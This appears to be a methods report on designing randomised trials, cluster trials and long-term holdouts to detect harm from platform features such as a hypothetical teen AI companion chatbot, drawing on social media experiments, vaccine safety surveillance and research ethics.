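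The same thing could happen in a trial of the companion feature. Suppose that in the third month the company improves how the whole app responds to signs of self-harm. Serious events might fall in both groups, and the difference between the groups might shrink because the app around the chatbot had become safer. The company should not delay such an improvement for the trial. It should keep a dated record of every change to either group's app and report the results before and after each major change separately. Bagchi and colleagues note that platforms do not register such changes publicly, so a company that knew researchers were studying it could temporarily improve its algorithm without their knowledge.

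### Switching X's algorithm on and off

The Meta experiments took the algorithmic feed away from people who had been using it, while a later experiment on X also gave it to people who had been using the chronological feed. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned US users to the algorithmic or chronological feed and paid them to keep it for about seven weeks in the summer of 2023. They worked without X's cooperation. About a quarter of the 4,965 people who finished had been using the chronological feed beforehand.

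Switching the algorithm on moved that quarter's views on policy and current events in a conservative direction by 0.12 standard deviations (95% range 0.04 to 0.21). For example, support for the issues Republicans prioritise rose by 4.7 percentage points. Switching it off for the others had no comparable effect. Neither change significantly affected people's party loyalties or hostility to the other side.

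Gauthier and colleagues found a likely reason for the difference. The algorithm led people to follow conservative activists, and people who already followed such accounts kept following them after it was switched off. This hysteresis may partly explain why the Meta experiments found no effect on attitudes. The explanation is not certain, because users had chosen their original feeds, and people who prefer a chronological feed might react differently to an algorithm. However, adjusting for age, education and other recorded characteristics did not remove the difference.

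The same could be true of the companion feature. If a company tested the chatbot only by taking it away from teenagers who had used it for a year, it might find no improvement in their mood, even if the chatbot had made them lonelier. The teenagers might have lost touch with friends, and those friendships would not resume within a few weeks.

### The case for randomising individuals

Trials on individuals measure the effect of changing one person's exposure, which is what many people want to know. A parent deciding whether to let a child use the chatbot, for example, cannot control what the child's classmates do. Felton makes a similar point and does not call for fewer randomised trials.

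Such trials can also detect real effects, as the deactivation and X experiments did. *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2024) describes another example, a 10-day experiment that changed how much hostile political content 1,256 X users saw. Seeing less of it for a week improved users' feelings towards the other party by about as much as those feelings normally worsen in three years. If a trial this small can detect an effect, the narrow range in Nyhan and colleagues' much larger trial is good evidence that seeing fewer like-minded posts for three months does little to change one adult's politics.

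Society-wide harm needs evidence beyond the fact that it is possible, because someone convinced of it could otherwise dismiss any trial that finds no harm. Some spillovers are also beneficial. Felton suggests, for instance, that widespread use of social media may increase pressure on companies to remove harmful content. The evidence on the size of spillovers is mixed. Braghieri and colleagues estimated an effect of 0.085 standard deviations from Facebook's arrival on whole campuses, which includes spillovers between students. That is not much larger than the 0.060 that Allcott and colleagues found for individuals who left Facebook. The comparison is loose, because the two studies differ in almost every other way, including the decade and the age of the users. However, Felton cites a 2026 trial by Nicholas Kuipers, Deni Irvani and Saiful Mujani, which suggests that people benefit more from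 leaving social media if others around them leave too.

If an individual trial shows that the chatbot clearly harms its users, the company has enough reason to withdraw it, and the true harm may be larger. If the trial finds no harm, the company still needs to consider spillover. Spillover may be a smaller problem for a private chatbot than for a feed, where one person's posts reach hundreds of others.

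### Randomising friend groups, schools and cities

To measure the effect of changing a product for everyone, a company has to change it for everyone in some groups and for nobody in others. It could give the chatbot to all the pupils at some randomly chosen schools and to none at the rest. Researchers call this cluster randomisation. Bak-Coleman and colleagues argue that only randomising whole parts of a social network avoids interference, and they knew of no social media trial that had done it. A platform can form the clusters from its records of who messages whom, using software that keeps most friendships within a cluster.

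The drawback is a loss of statistical power. Pupils at the same school share teachers, exams and local events, so 200 answers from one school contain less information than 200 from teenagers all over the country. The design effect is the factor by which the sample has to grow to make up for this:

design effect = 1 + (*m* − 1) × *ρ*

Here *m* is the number of answers from each cluster. The intracluster correlation, *ρ*, is the share of the total variance in scores that comes from differences between clusters. With 200 answers per school and a *ρ* of 0.02, the design effect is 1 + 199 × 0.02, or about 5.

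The next table shows what a company would need to detect a rise of 0.25 points on the PHQ-8 with 80% power. The correlations are assumptions, so a company should estimate them from its own surveys before a trial.

| Unit randomised | Answers per unit | *ρ* | Design effect | Answers per group | Units per group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teenager | 1 | n/a | 1 | 6,300 | 6,300 |
| Friend cluster | 10 | 0.05 | 1.45 | 9,100 | 910 |
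| School | 200 | 0.02 | 5 | 31,000 | 160 |
| City | 10,000 | 0.005 | 51 | 320,000 | 32 |

Collecting more answers from the same clusters soon adds little. However many pupils reply, a school gives no more information than 1/*ρ* independent answers would. If *ρ* is 0.02, that limit is 50, and the first 200 replies already give as much information as 40 independent answers. A company that needs more power should add schools. Its analysis also has to allow for the correlation, as with repeated sessions by the same user. Otherwise, with 200 answers per school, a harmless chatbot would have a 38% chance of causing a false alarm.

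Cluster trials may measure a larger effect, which partly offsets their need for more answers. In the example where spillover halved the measured harm, an individual trial would have to detect a difference of 0.2 points and would need 9,800 answers per group. A trial that randomised schools would have to detect 0.4 points, which takes a quarter as many independent answers. The design effect would raise that number to about 12,200 per group, from 61 schools. This is only a quarter more than the individual trial needs, and the school trial would measure the harm of a full release.

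This assumes that all of a teenager's friends go to the same school. If 30% of them go elsewhere, the trial would measure a harm of 0.34 points instead of 0.4. Larger clusters such as cities contain more of each person's friendships, but there are fewer of them to randomise. A company that already releases features region by region in random order, as in a stepped-wedge trial, could use the regions as its clusters.

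A platform can turn off a feature for an entire cluster, but outside researchers can only ask people to change their behaviour. In the trial by Kuipers and colleagues, about 33% of the people around the main participants deactivated when asked. If the same proportion of a teenager's friends changed their behaviour in the chatbot example, a trial would find 0.27 of the 0.4 points.

### Varying the share of users between clusters

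A cluster trial that gives the chatbot to everyone or no one in each school measures the total harm, but not how much of it comes through friends. A two-stage trial can separate that harm from the harm caused by a pupil's own use. The company first randomly assigns each school the share of its pupils who will get the chatbot, such as none, half or all. In the schools assigned to half, it then randomly chooses which pupils get it.

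If teenagers had friends only at their own school, the results would match the earlier table. In schools where half the pupils were given the chatbot, pupils with it would score 0.2 points higher than pupils without it, which is the effect of a teenager's own use. Pupils without it in those schools would score 0.1 points higher than pupils in schools where nobody had it. That difference would come entirely from spillover, because neither group has the chatbot. Schools where everyone had it would average 0.4 points higher than schools where nobody did.

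Adding schools where 25% or 75% of pupils have the chatbot would show whether harm rises steadily or jumps once most pupils have it, as in the power grid example. But detecting the 0.1-point difference from spillover would take about 1,200 schools of each kind, with 100 answers from each school.

Felton also suggests a smaller design, in which a company gives the chatbot to some teenagers and their closest friends and withholds it from other teenagers and their closest friends. The company would then survey only the teenager at the centre of each group. This would capture most of the spillover if it passes mainly between close friends, as it did with the voting message.

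Some effects spread too widely for any of these designs. If chatbots changed how an entire country's schools or news outlets worked, every cluster would change, and researchers would have to compare countries or use simulations. *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026) simulates giving every user a chronological feed. The average user retweeted 1.5 fewer posts, but engagement rose in about a third of the months. The simulated chronological feed shows users only accounts they have already retweeted, so the simulation cannot reproduce people discovering and following new accounts. Gauthier and colleagues identified this as a likely source of the algorithm's lasting effect.

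## Controlled tests after full release

When a company releases the companion feature to everyone, it normally loses its control group. If the earlier tests were too short or too small to detect harm, the company can no longer tell how the chatbot is affecting teenagers. Lubin and Gilbert's proposal would keep a comparison going after the release.

### Adding measures of harm to existing tests

Lubin and Gilbert want platforms to use their existing A/B tests to measure users' mental health and trust in other people. The requirement would cover any change that could plausibly affect a whole population, such as a new ranking algorithm, but not a new button colour. Besides questionnaires such as the PHQ-8, they suggest the Photographic Affect Meter, which estimates people's mood from their choice of one of 25 images.

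If an A/B test is too small to be conclusive, the next step would be a test on the live product. Unlike a Phase IV drug trial, that test might not follow an earlier trial large enough to weigh the main benefits and risks. It could be the first test large enough to detect the harm, and by then millions of people would have the feature.

Lubin and Gilbert describe three versions of the test, which differ in what the control group goes without.

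| The control group goes without | Best suited to | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| One new feature | A major launch, such as the companion feature | It misses harm from the many small updates that follow |
| All of one team's recent changes | A team that releases small updates constantly | It cannot show which update did the harm |
| All recent changes to the product | Any product, including one whose teams have no holdouts | It cannot show which team's work did the harm |

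They consider the third version the easiest to apply everywhere. If a test showed harm, the platform would return to its last version that had passed. Under the second and third versions, individual updates don't have to pass, so a company could keep a slightly harmful update if its other updates made up for it.

Returning to an old version also removes the good updates. Suppose a team releases 32 updates in a quarter and the test finds that together they made teenagers' mood worse. If one update caused the decline, the team could find it by repeatedly restoring half of the possible causes, but that would take five more tests of three months each. The team could instead randomise each update separately from the start, so that the same users provide evidence about all 32. It would still need large samples, because each update's effect would probably be small.

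The duties grow with the size of the platform.

| Monthly users | Duty |
|---|---|
| 1 million | Submit a plan for measuring structural harm |
| 10 million | Collect data on structural harm consistently |
| 50 million | Assess the product's overall effect every quarter, with enforcement |
| 100 million | Assess it every month, and test specific rollouts in any part of the product with at least 50 million users |

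The companion app has 100 million users, so it would need monthly assessments. But under the last threshold, the company would not have to test the chatbot separately if only 40 million of those users used it, even if they included every teenager on the app. A lower threshold for features that children use would close this gap.

Lubin and Gilbert expect most products to pass easily because the standard for structural harm is high. Passing would be reassuring only if the tests were large enough to detect a harmful product.

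### A version for courts

Lubin and colleagues adapted the idea for lawsuits over harm to children. A court could impose their plan after a ruling, or the two sides could agree to it in a settlement. Besides adding measures of harm to its experiments, the company would have three main obligations:

- It would keep a universal holdout, a group of users who receive no new product updates for a set period. The comparison would follow the company's own planning cycle, usually six or twelve months. The holdout would still get any change that it would be unethical to withhold, which presumably includes security fixes and protections against self-harm.
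- It would show outside experts a running list of its experiments with their results, along with its product plans and the goals it sets for its teams. The experts could then see how often the company accepted more harm in exchange for more use.
- It would fund the programme as part of the judgment or settlement, including large, regular surveys by independent researchers. These would cover users of rival products too, so the researchers could check whether a change in teenagers' experiences was specific to one company.

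The outside surveys matter because a universal holdout measures only what has changed since it began. If the app was already harming teenagers, users in the holdout would keep the harmful version and could look no worse off than everyone else. A survey that found far more bullying on one app than on its rivals would give the court reason to examine the older features, though it would not prove they were the cause.

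The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Better Feeds* recommends that platforms continuously run holdouts of 12 months or more, publish the combined results, and submit to an independent audit. A holdout that restarts every six months would miss an effect that takes eight months to appear.

Courts may not have adopted these ideas. Huamani and Schuettler's list of safeguards in the New Mexico order on Meta does not include a holdout.

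### Withholding the feature

A holdout is the simplest way to keep a control group. The company gives the chatbot to everyone except a random 5% of teenagers, and compares the two groups for months. This estimates how getting and keeping the chatbot affects a teenager whose friends mostly have it too.

The comparison becomes less reliable with time, as some held-out teenagers open a second account, borrow a friend's phone or turn to another company's chatbot. Suppose the chatbot raises the rate of serious events by 20%, and a fifth of the holdout uses a rival that is just as harmful. The holdout's rate would rise by 4%, and the measured effect would fall from 20% to about 15%. That figure understates how dangerous companion chatbots are, but correctly describes the risk this one adds where rivals are available.

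The company should follow everyone it originally assigned, including those who leave the app. It should also assign 5% of new users to the holdout when they join, because otherwise the holdout would gradually become a group of long-standing users.

If a feature is good, a holdout keeps some users from benefiting from it. If the chatbot lowered the rate of serious events by 10%, withholding it from 500,000 teenagers for six months would fail to prevent 30 events. Holdouts also take staff time. Xu and colleagues found that nobody learned anything from most long-term holdouts at LinkedIn. They recommend a holdout only when it has a clear purpose, such as when users may take time to discover a feature or when its effect may fade.

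### Withdrawing the feature

If a company has released a feature without a holdout, it can still remove the feature from a random group of users. This test estimates the effect of losing the feature, which may differ from the effect of never having had it.

Suppose the average PHQ-8 scores are as follows.

| Group | Average score |
|---|---|
| Never had the chatbot | 6.0 |
| Still has it | 6.4 |
| Lost it a week ago | 6.7 |
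| Lost it three months ago | 6.2 |

The chatbot has made teenagers' mood worse by 0.4 points. But after one week, a test that withdrew it from some of them would make it appear to improve mood by 0.3 points, because those who had just lost it were upset. After three months, the test would show harm of 0.2 points, only half the true amount, because some of the damage remains after teenagers stop using the chatbot. Similarly, switching X's algorithm off did not reverse the changes in opinion that switching it on had caused.

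A company should therefore survey people several times after withdrawing the chatbot and give less weight to responses from the first few weeks. It should also warn teenagers in advance and offer other support, since those who depend on the chatbot most may react badly. The test becomes less useful if teenagers switch to a similar chatbot.

### Encouraging people to use the feature

A company can run an encouragement trial without withholding the feature from anyone. It shows a random half of teenagers a prompt to try the chatbot, then compares everyone who saw the prompt with everyone who did not. Comparing people by what the researchers assigned them, whether or not they followed it, gives the intention-to-treat effect. To estimate the effect of using the chatbot, the company divides by the difference in use:

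effect of use = difference in outcome / difference in share using the feature

If 40% of prompted teenagers and 30% of unprompted teenagers use the chatbot, and the prompted group's average PHQ-8 score is 0.03 points higher, the estimated effect of using it is 0.03/0.10, or 0.3 points. This estimate applies to teenagers who use the chatbot only if prompted. It is weak evidence about those who would use it anyway, who may be the loneliest. It also assumes that the prompt affects mood only by increasing use, and that it discourages no one from using the chatbot.

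The weakness of this method is that it needs a large sample. The company would have to detect a difference of 0.03 points, which takes about 436,000 answers from each group. If everyone in one group used the chatbot and nobody in the other did, it would need only 4,400 from each. The required sample grows as more of the unprompted teenagers discover the chatbot. If the gap in use between the groups fell from 10 percentage points to 5, the trial would need four times as many answers.

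A stronger incentive improves compliance. In the X experiment, Gauthier and colleagues paid people to keep their assigned feed, and about 85% reported doing so always or most of the time. The published results are intention-to-treat effects. If the other 15% of each group had used the opposite feed throughout, the groups' use of each feed would have differed by 70 percentage points, and the 0.12-standard-deviation shift in opinion would correspond to a shift of about 0.17 standard deviations among people whose feed the assignment changed.

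### Twitter's 1% holdout

When Twitter began personalising timelines with an algorithm in 2016, it kept a random 1% of users worldwide on the old version for years as a holdout. The old version showed posts from the accounts they followed, newest first. *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter* (Huszár, Hardt and colleagues, 2021) compared this holdout, which included nearly 2 million daily active accounts, with a treatment group of 4% of users who had the personalised timeline.

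They examined posts by politicians in seven countries from April to August 2020, and calculated how much further each party's posts spread with the algorithm:

amplification = (share of treatment group who saw the posts / share of holdout who saw them) − 1

An amplification of 100% means that the algorithm doubled a party's reach. In Canada the figure was 43% for the Liberals and 167% for the Conservatives. In Britain it was 112% for Labour and 176% for the Conservatives. The main right-wing party gained significantly more than the main left-wing party in all seven countries except Germany, where the difference was not significant. Far-left and far-right parties generally gained less than moderate ones.

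Individual politicians on the right did not gain significantly more than those on the left. This is compatible with the party results because politicians' audiences overlap. Two politicians who each reach an extra 1,000 people add 2,000 to their party's reach if those are different people, but only 1,000 if they are the same people.

Huszár and colleagues note two limitations of the experiment. People in the holdout saw posts that other users had found through the algorithm and shared, which probably made the groups more alike and the measured effects too small. Twitter used differences between the groups to improve its algorithm, so the treatment kept changing, partly because of the experiment.

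The study shows that a platform can maintain a random control group for at least four years. But it measured what people saw, and did not establish whether the algorithm changed their mood or opinions. Twitter could have surveyed users about this. If 2% of the holdout's 2 million daily users had responded, along with as many people from the treatment group, the roughly 40,000 responses from each group would have been enough to detect a difference in mood of 0.02 standard deviations. However, a survey of daily users would have missed people who had quit Twitter since 2016, and the algorithm may have influenced who stayed.

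### How researchers monitor drugs and vaccines after approval

Most safety monitoring of approved medicines does not use randomised trials. It often begins with spontaneous reports, which doctors and patients send when they suspect a side effect. *Machine learning-assisted mRNA vaccine pharmacovigilance*, a 2026 review, notes that these reports are often late and that many cases go unreported. It also cites a study of a large Israeli health organisation that found 2.13 cases of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart, per 100,000 people who had received a COVID-19 vaccine.

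The original trials could not have detected a risk that small. According to *Responses to Common Misconceptions Relating to COVID-19 Variant-Adapted mRNA Vaccines*, the main trials of the two mRNA vaccines enrolled more than 43,500 and 30,000 people. If half of the larger trial's participants received the vaccine, the expected number of cases among them at the Israeli rate would be about 0.5.

A similar problem arose with MMRV, a single vaccine against measles, mumps, rubella and chickenpox. *Combination Measles-Mumps-Rubella-Varicella Vaccine in Healthy Children* pooled randomised trials and found no significant increase in seizures from fever compared with giving the chickenpox vaccine separately or not at all. Studies after approval found that the risk roughly doubled for several days in the second week after a first dose. *Issues in pediatric vaccine-preventable diseases in low- to middle-income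 countries* gives an estimate of 4.3 extra cases per 10,000 doses.

Researchers look for such risks in health records, which they test repeatedly as new cases arrive. A common method is the maximised sequential probability ratio test, or maxSPRT. Wald's original test compares no effect with one specific increase, such as 20%. *Adjusting for both sequential testing and systematic error in safety surveillance* explains the steps of the newer test:

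1. Before monitoring begins, researchers calculate a threshold from the acceptable false alarm rate, the number of planned looks and the amount of data they expect at each one.
2. At each look, they find the increase in risk that best fits the data so far.
3. They calculate how many times as likely the data are with that increase as with no increase, and take the logarithm.
4. If the result is above the threshold, they declare a signal.

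Suppose researchers expect 10 cases and see 20. The best-fitting increase is a doubling, and the data are about 48 times as likely with a doubling as with no increase. The natural logarithm of 48 is about 3.9. The test always uses the increase that makes the evidence for harm look strongest, so the threshold has to allow for this as well as for repeated looks at the data.

*Signal Detection and Monitoring Based on Longitudinal Healthcare Data* describes a trial of the method on the records of about 8 million insured Americans over six years. The method detected the known risks of four out of five drugs and gave no signal for two allergy drugs that the researchers had included to check for false alarms.

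### What vaccine monitoring lacks

The main weakness of this monitoring is the comparison group. *Robust Alpha Spending for Unstable Data* (Silva and Maro, 2026) cites a review which found that a large majority of recent sequential vaccine studies compared vaccinated people with historical rates. For example, *Active Surveillance for COVID-19 Vaccine Safety Using Sequential Analysis in Korea* describes monthly tests against normally expected rates.

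Comparisons with historical rates can mislead. *Vaccine Safety Surveillance Systems* describes an early test of the Vaccine Safety Datalink, a US system that checks health records weekly. Its developers compared an older whooping cough vaccine with its newer replacement. They knew the older vaccine caused more seizures, but it appeared safer in the test. They found that recorded seizures had risen strongly over time, most likely because data collection had improved.

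The same mistake could make a harmless chatbot look dangerous. If hospitals began recording 10% more cases of self-harm just as the company released the chatbot, the monthly total among the app's teenagers would rise from 1,000 to 1,100. Compared with the historical rate, the new total would have a z-score of 3.2, which looks like strong evidence of harm. With a random holdout, recorded cases would rise by 10% in both groups, so the comparison would remain fair.

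Some vaccine studies compare each person with themselves instead of using historical rates. In an example from Silva and Maro, researchers count cases in the first 28 days after vaccination and in the following 56 days. If the vaccine is harmless, each case has a one-in-three chance of falling in the first period, so the probability that the first four cases all do is 1.2%. This method works for harms that soon pass, but not for harm that builds up over months of conversations.

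The example also shows how corrections to the records can undo a result. If a later review moves one of the four cases into the second period, the chance of a result at least that extreme rises to 11%. Silva and Maro propose setting a stricter threshold at the start, assuming that some proportion of records, such as 10%, may turn out to be wrong. A platform would need similar protection, since a hospital may later decide that an injury was accidental, or someone recorded as 15 may turn out to be 30.

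Platforms could therefore improve on vaccine monitoring by adding a randomised control group. A version of maxSPRT already exists for studies that compare two groups over the same period. For a 5% holdout, it would test whether more than 95% of serious events occurred among the 95% of teenagers who had the chatbot. But vaccine researchers have access to medical records, and platforms usually don't. Without them, the company would have to rely on surveys or find a way for hospitals to link admissions to the two groups without revealing anyone's identity.

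### The cost of finding harm late

A holdout can detect harm only while most users are exposed to it. In a 5% teenage holdout, 500,000 teenagers go without the chatbot and 9.5 million have it. If the chatbot were harmless, the company would expect 300 serious events over six months in the holdout and 5,700 among the teenagers with the chatbot. The comparison would have 80% power to detect a 16.7% rise, but by then a rise of that size would have caused about 950 extra events.

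A one-month test on half of all teenagers would detect a rise nearly as small, 18.5%, which would cause only about 93 extra events. The test would miss a harm that develops slowly, but a trial can run longer without including so many people. The next table assumes that the chatbot raises the rate by 20% from the first day and the company analyses the results once, when the test reaches 80% power.

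| Design | Teenagers with the chatbot | Control group | Time needed | Extra events by then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% holdout | 9.9 million | 100,000 | 20 months | 3,900 |
| 5% holdout | 9.5 million | 500,000 | 4.2 months | 790 |
| 10% holdout | 9 million | 1 million | 2.2 months | 400 |
| 50% test | 5 million | 5 million | 0.9 months | 86 |
| Trial before full release | 1 million | 1 million | 4.3 months | 86 |

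The trial in the last row takes about as long as the 5% holdout and causes about a ninth as many extra events. The sample-size formula for rare events explains why. If *k* teenagers have the chatbot for each one in the control group, and it raises the rate by a proportion *r*, then:

extra events by the time the test has 80% power = 7.85 × (*k* + 1 + *r*)/*r*

For equal groups *k* is 1, and for a 5% holdout it is 19. The precision of a comparison depends mostly on the size of the smaller group, so giving the chatbot to millions more teenagers does a great deal of harm and makes the comparison only slightly more precise.

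The release causes these extra events, and the holdout only helps the company detect them. If the company released the chatbot to everyone with no control group, a 16.7% rise would mean about 4,000 extra events in two years, and the company might never notice. A holdout is therefore much better than having no control group, but it is a poor substitute for a trial before release.

### When the release should wait

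Waiting also does harm if the chatbot helps people. Suppose the company thinks the chatbot may either raise the rate of serious events by 20% or lower it by 10%. The company can release it with a 5% holdout, or first run the trial with 1 million teenagers in each group. Running the trial first would avoid about 700 serious events if the chatbot is harmful, but would fail to prevent about 370 if it is beneficial. On these figures, waiting is better if harm is more than about half as likely as benefit.

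This calculation counts only serious events and assumes that the company withdraws the chatbot as soon as it detects harm. The case for waiting is stronger if the company would take months to act, if the harm would continue after the chatbot is withdrawn, or if there is already a specific reason for concern, such as a rise in sleeplessness in an early ramp. Teenagers would enjoy the chatbot, which is a reason to release it sooner, but a few months' delay is a modest loss for most of them.

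A follow-on test is easier to justify when an earlier trial has ruled out a large harm. A trial with 1 million teenagers in each group would take over 16 months to detect a rise of 10%. Few companies would delay a release that long, and doing so could deprive millions of people of something useful because of a risk that may not exist. A holdout lets them use the feature while the company gathers evidence. A holdout is also the better choice when a change is very unlikely to do serious harm and the company can undo it quickly.

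If a harmful feature is already on the market, the company can no longer delay its release, but it can choose a larger control group. Withdrawing the chatbot from 20% of teenagers instead of 5% would give a faster answer and protect more of them, though it would also upset more of them.

### A protocol for the companion feature

The table shows one possible plan, with random assignment in every phase. The z-scores for phases 2, 3 and 4 each allow about a 5% chance of stopping a harmless chatbot on the main outcome.

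| Phase | With the chatbot | Control group | Main outcome | Length | Stop for harm if |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 adults | 10,000 adults | Dangerous replies | 1 month | Reviewers confirm a reply that encourages self-harm |
| 2 | 20,000 teenagers | 20,000 teenagers | PHQ-8 score | 3 months | The z-score reaches 1.99 at any monthly look |
| 3 | 1 million teenagers | 1 million teenagers | Serious events | 5 months | The z-score reaches 2.12 at any monthly look |
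| 4 | 9.5 million teenagers | 500,000 teenagers | Serious events | 12 months | The z-score reaches 2.31 at any monthly look |

Phase 1 is meant to find obvious faults. Finding none would not rule out rare ones, and teenagers might trigger faults that adults did not.

For phase 2, the company would recruit teenagers who had agreed in advance to answer surveys. If 70% of them replied and the analysis adjusted for their pre-trial scores, the company could detect a rise of about 0.13 points on the PHQ-8. The chatbot would move to phase 3 only if the 95% interval ruled out a rise of 0.3 points, which would require a measured rise below about 0.2. The company would also measure sleep and time with friends.

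Phase 3 adds one condition to the five-month trial from the earlier plan. The company would release the chatbot more widely only if the results ruled out a 20% rise in serious events. If the control group had 500 events, the chatbot group could have no more than about 530. A harmless chatbot would pass about 80% of the time. If the chatbot neither passed nor crossed the harm boundary, the company would extend the trial and keep withholding the chatbot from the other 8 million teenagers. To include harm that spreads between friends, the company would have to assign whole schools or friend groups to either the chatbot or the control group.

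Phase 4, the follow-on live test, is still necessary because 500 events in each group would not rule out a rise of up to 13%, or about 125 extra events a month among 9.5 million teenagers. With a year of holdout data, the company could detect a rise of about 12% if it analyzed the data once, or a slightly larger rise if it analyzed the data monthly. It would reserve part of its allowed false alarm rate for testing events after a teenager's sixth month with the chatbot, which no earlier phase could have measured. It would also survey both groups about mood after three, six and twelve months.

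The chatbot would reach most teenagers after nine months of testing, compared with five days in Uber's example. If it raised serious events by 20%, it would cause about 100 extra events over the full five months of phase 3, or fewer if the trial stopped early.

A major update during phase 4, such as a new underlying AI model, would go back to phase 2. The company would compare teenagers using the new version with the holdout as well as with those using the current chatbot, because the current chatbot might already be harmful. After twelve months, the company could offer the chatbot to the teenagers in the holdout and form a new holdout from those who had just joined the app.

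## Who approves, watches and stops a trial

Under the four-phase plan for the companion feature, the company would write the rules, count the serious events and decide whether the chatbot had passed. It would also lose money if the chatbot failed. A drug company has the same conflict of interest, so other people make some of these decisions in drug trials. The table compares the plan with drug trials, using "sponsor" for the organisation responsible for a trial.

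| Check | In a drug trial | At a platform or AI company |
|---|---|---|
| Registration | The sponsor publishes its plan, including the main outcome, in a public register | Staff keep an internal record of experiments, which outsiders rarely see |
| Ethics review | A committee must approve the trial before anyone takes part | Some companies review sensitive research internally, but many A/B tests get no ethics review |
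| Data monitoring | In many large trials, an independent committee sees the results as they arrive and can recommend stopping | The company's own staff and software watch the results |
| Decision to release | A regulator must approve the drug | The company decides, though EU and UK law make it assess the risks of some changes first |

Knott, Pedreschi and colleagues (2024) argue in *Social Media Governance Policy Brief* that A/B tests and drug trials are so similar in method that regulators could apply medical safeguards to platforms.

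### Registering the plan

Since 2005, leading medical journals have generally refused to publish a trial unless its sponsor registered it before enrolling patients. Registration makes it harder to change the main outcome after seeing the data or to hide a trial that went badly.

Suppose the chatbot does harm and the company runs five separate trials, each with an 80% chance of detecting it. The chance that at least one trial misses the harm is 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67%. Without a register, the company could publish only that trial, and nobody outside would know about the other four.

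*Experiments are the Best Kind of Transparency* (Thorburn, Stray and Bengani, 2024) says that large platforms run hundreds of experiments a week and rarely publish the results. Registering them all would make the important ones hard to find. A company could instead register only trials of major features, such as phases 2 to 4 for the chatbot. If it doesn't want competitors to read about an unreleased product, it could give a dated copy of the plan to an outside body, which would publish it when the feature launched or after a fixed period. The body would also have to publish plans for features that the company abandoned, because those trials are the most likely to have found harm.

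### The emotional contagion study

Ethics committees check that a trial's risks are reasonable and that participants have agreed to take them. In the United States, such a committee needs at least five members, including one who is not a scientist and one with no other tie to the institution. US federal rules on research ethics mainly cover government-funded research and trials of medical products, so they usually don't apply to a platform's own experiments.

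In June 2014 a Facebook data scientist and two academics published an experiment that exposed this gap. For one week in January 2012, Facebook had changed the News Feeds of some of 689,003 users. One group saw fewer of their friends' posts that contained positive words, and another saw fewer that contained negative words. Two control groups lost posts at random. People who saw fewer positive posts then used about one fewer positive word per thousand in their own posts, and slightly more negative words. The effects were tiny, at most about 0.02 standard deviations, and the words people write are weak evidence of how they feel.

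Many people were angry when they learned that Facebook had tried to change participants' emotions without telling them about the study or giving them a way to opt out. Critics objected that some participants might have been depressed, and that accepting a website's terms of use is not informed consent. Cornell University's ethics committee had decided it did not need to review the study, because Facebook had collected the data and Cornell's researchers had worked only with the results. The journal later published a note of concern about consent but did not retract the paper. Facebook introduced an internal review process for sensitive research later that year.

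Defenders replied that Facebook was already deciding which posts people saw without knowing how this affected them. If it had changed the feed for everyone and measured nothing, few would have called that an experiment, but more people would have faced the same risk and nobody would have learned anything.

People seem to judge a randomized trial differently from a policy applied to everyone. In 2019 the bioethicist Michelle Meyer and colleagues published 16 studies with 5,873 participants, who often accepted giving everyone policy A or giving everyone policy B, but objected to randomly assigning people to A or B to find out which was better. This pattern appeared even when neither policy was objectionable in itself.

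The defenders' argument is strong when a company compares two versions that it would be willing to release without a trial. The companion feature is one example, because without a trial it would go to 10 million teenagers in a five-day rollout. The argument is weaker for the contagion study, which hid cheerful posts to test a theory about emotion. Facebook had no evident plan to hide them from everyone. The argument also assumes that the company will act on what it learns. If it keeps an alarming result private, as school districts accuse Meta of doing with Project Mercury, the participants have taken a risk for nothing.

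### How much consent to ask for

Knott and colleagues point out that Twitter relied on its terms of use for consent to its 1% holdout, while participants in the Meta election experiments explicitly agreed to take part. They consider explicit consent vital for any experiment that outside researchers start.

However, explicit consent can make a trial too small. In one election experiment, only 1.3% of the people invited accepted. At that rate, inviting all 10 million of the app's teenagers would give 65,000 people in each group. If most of them answered a survey, the company could detect a change in mood of 0.02 standard deviations. But it would expect only six or seven serious events a month in each group, so it could detect only a very large rise in those events. People who volunteer for a study of chatbots may also differ from those who do not.

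A reasonable compromise would be to ask for explicit consent in the second phase of the companion trial, where teenagers answer surveys, and to use a notice in the third. The notice would state plainly that the company is testing whether the chatbot affects health, and would let anyone turn the chatbot off. An ethics committee would have to agree that a notice was enough. US research rules let committees waive consent in some low-risk studies that would otherwise be impractical, but a committee might well decide that a trial that counts hospital admissions for self-harm is not low-risk.

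### Teenagers

Anyone who viewed Facebook in English was eligible for the emotional contagion study, so it could have included users as young as 13. US rules for federally funded research normally require a parent's permission and the child's own agreement before a child takes part, but a 13-year-old can usually accept an app's terms without a parent.

For the companion feature, the company should ask for both in any phase with mood surveys. Requiring parental permission could bias the results, because teenagers who are unhappy at home may be less likely to get it and may also be the most affected by the chatbot. The company could estimate this bias by comparing participants' and non-participants' night-time use of the app before the trial.

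Surveys also create a duty to respond. If a teenager reports thoughts of suicide, somebody has to read the answer promptly and know what to do. The PHQ-8 leaves out the question about suicidal thoughts in the nine-question version, so researchers who use it avoid part of this problem but don't collect those answers. A trial with 20,000 teenagers in each group would need trained staff and a list of local helplines before the first survey went out.

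### Holdouts

Critics objected to the contagion study because Facebook did something to people without asking them. In a holdout, the company leaves people as they were. It is hard to see why it should need a teenager's consent to withhold a new chatbot when it gave the chatbot to the other 9.5 million without asking them.

A holdout may withhold a feature that protects people, so the company should end it early if there is strong evidence that the feature helps. The company also needs data about people in the holdout. Linking their accounts to hospital admissions intrudes on their privacy as much as it does for teenagers who have the chatbot, and requires the same legal basis or consent.

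### Data monitoring committees

A data monitoring committee is a small independent group, usually of doctors and at least one statistician, that examines a trial's results while the trial is running. In most trials with a committee, the sponsor's staff do not see which group of participants is doing better. This prevents them from changing the trial to suit the results, or from pressing to extend it when the results are bad.

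In April 1989, the committee for the trial of heart-rhythm drugs recommended stopping two of them. By the final count, 63 of the 755 patients on those two drugs had died, compared with 26 of the 743 on placebo. Researchers continued testing the third drug but later stopped that too.

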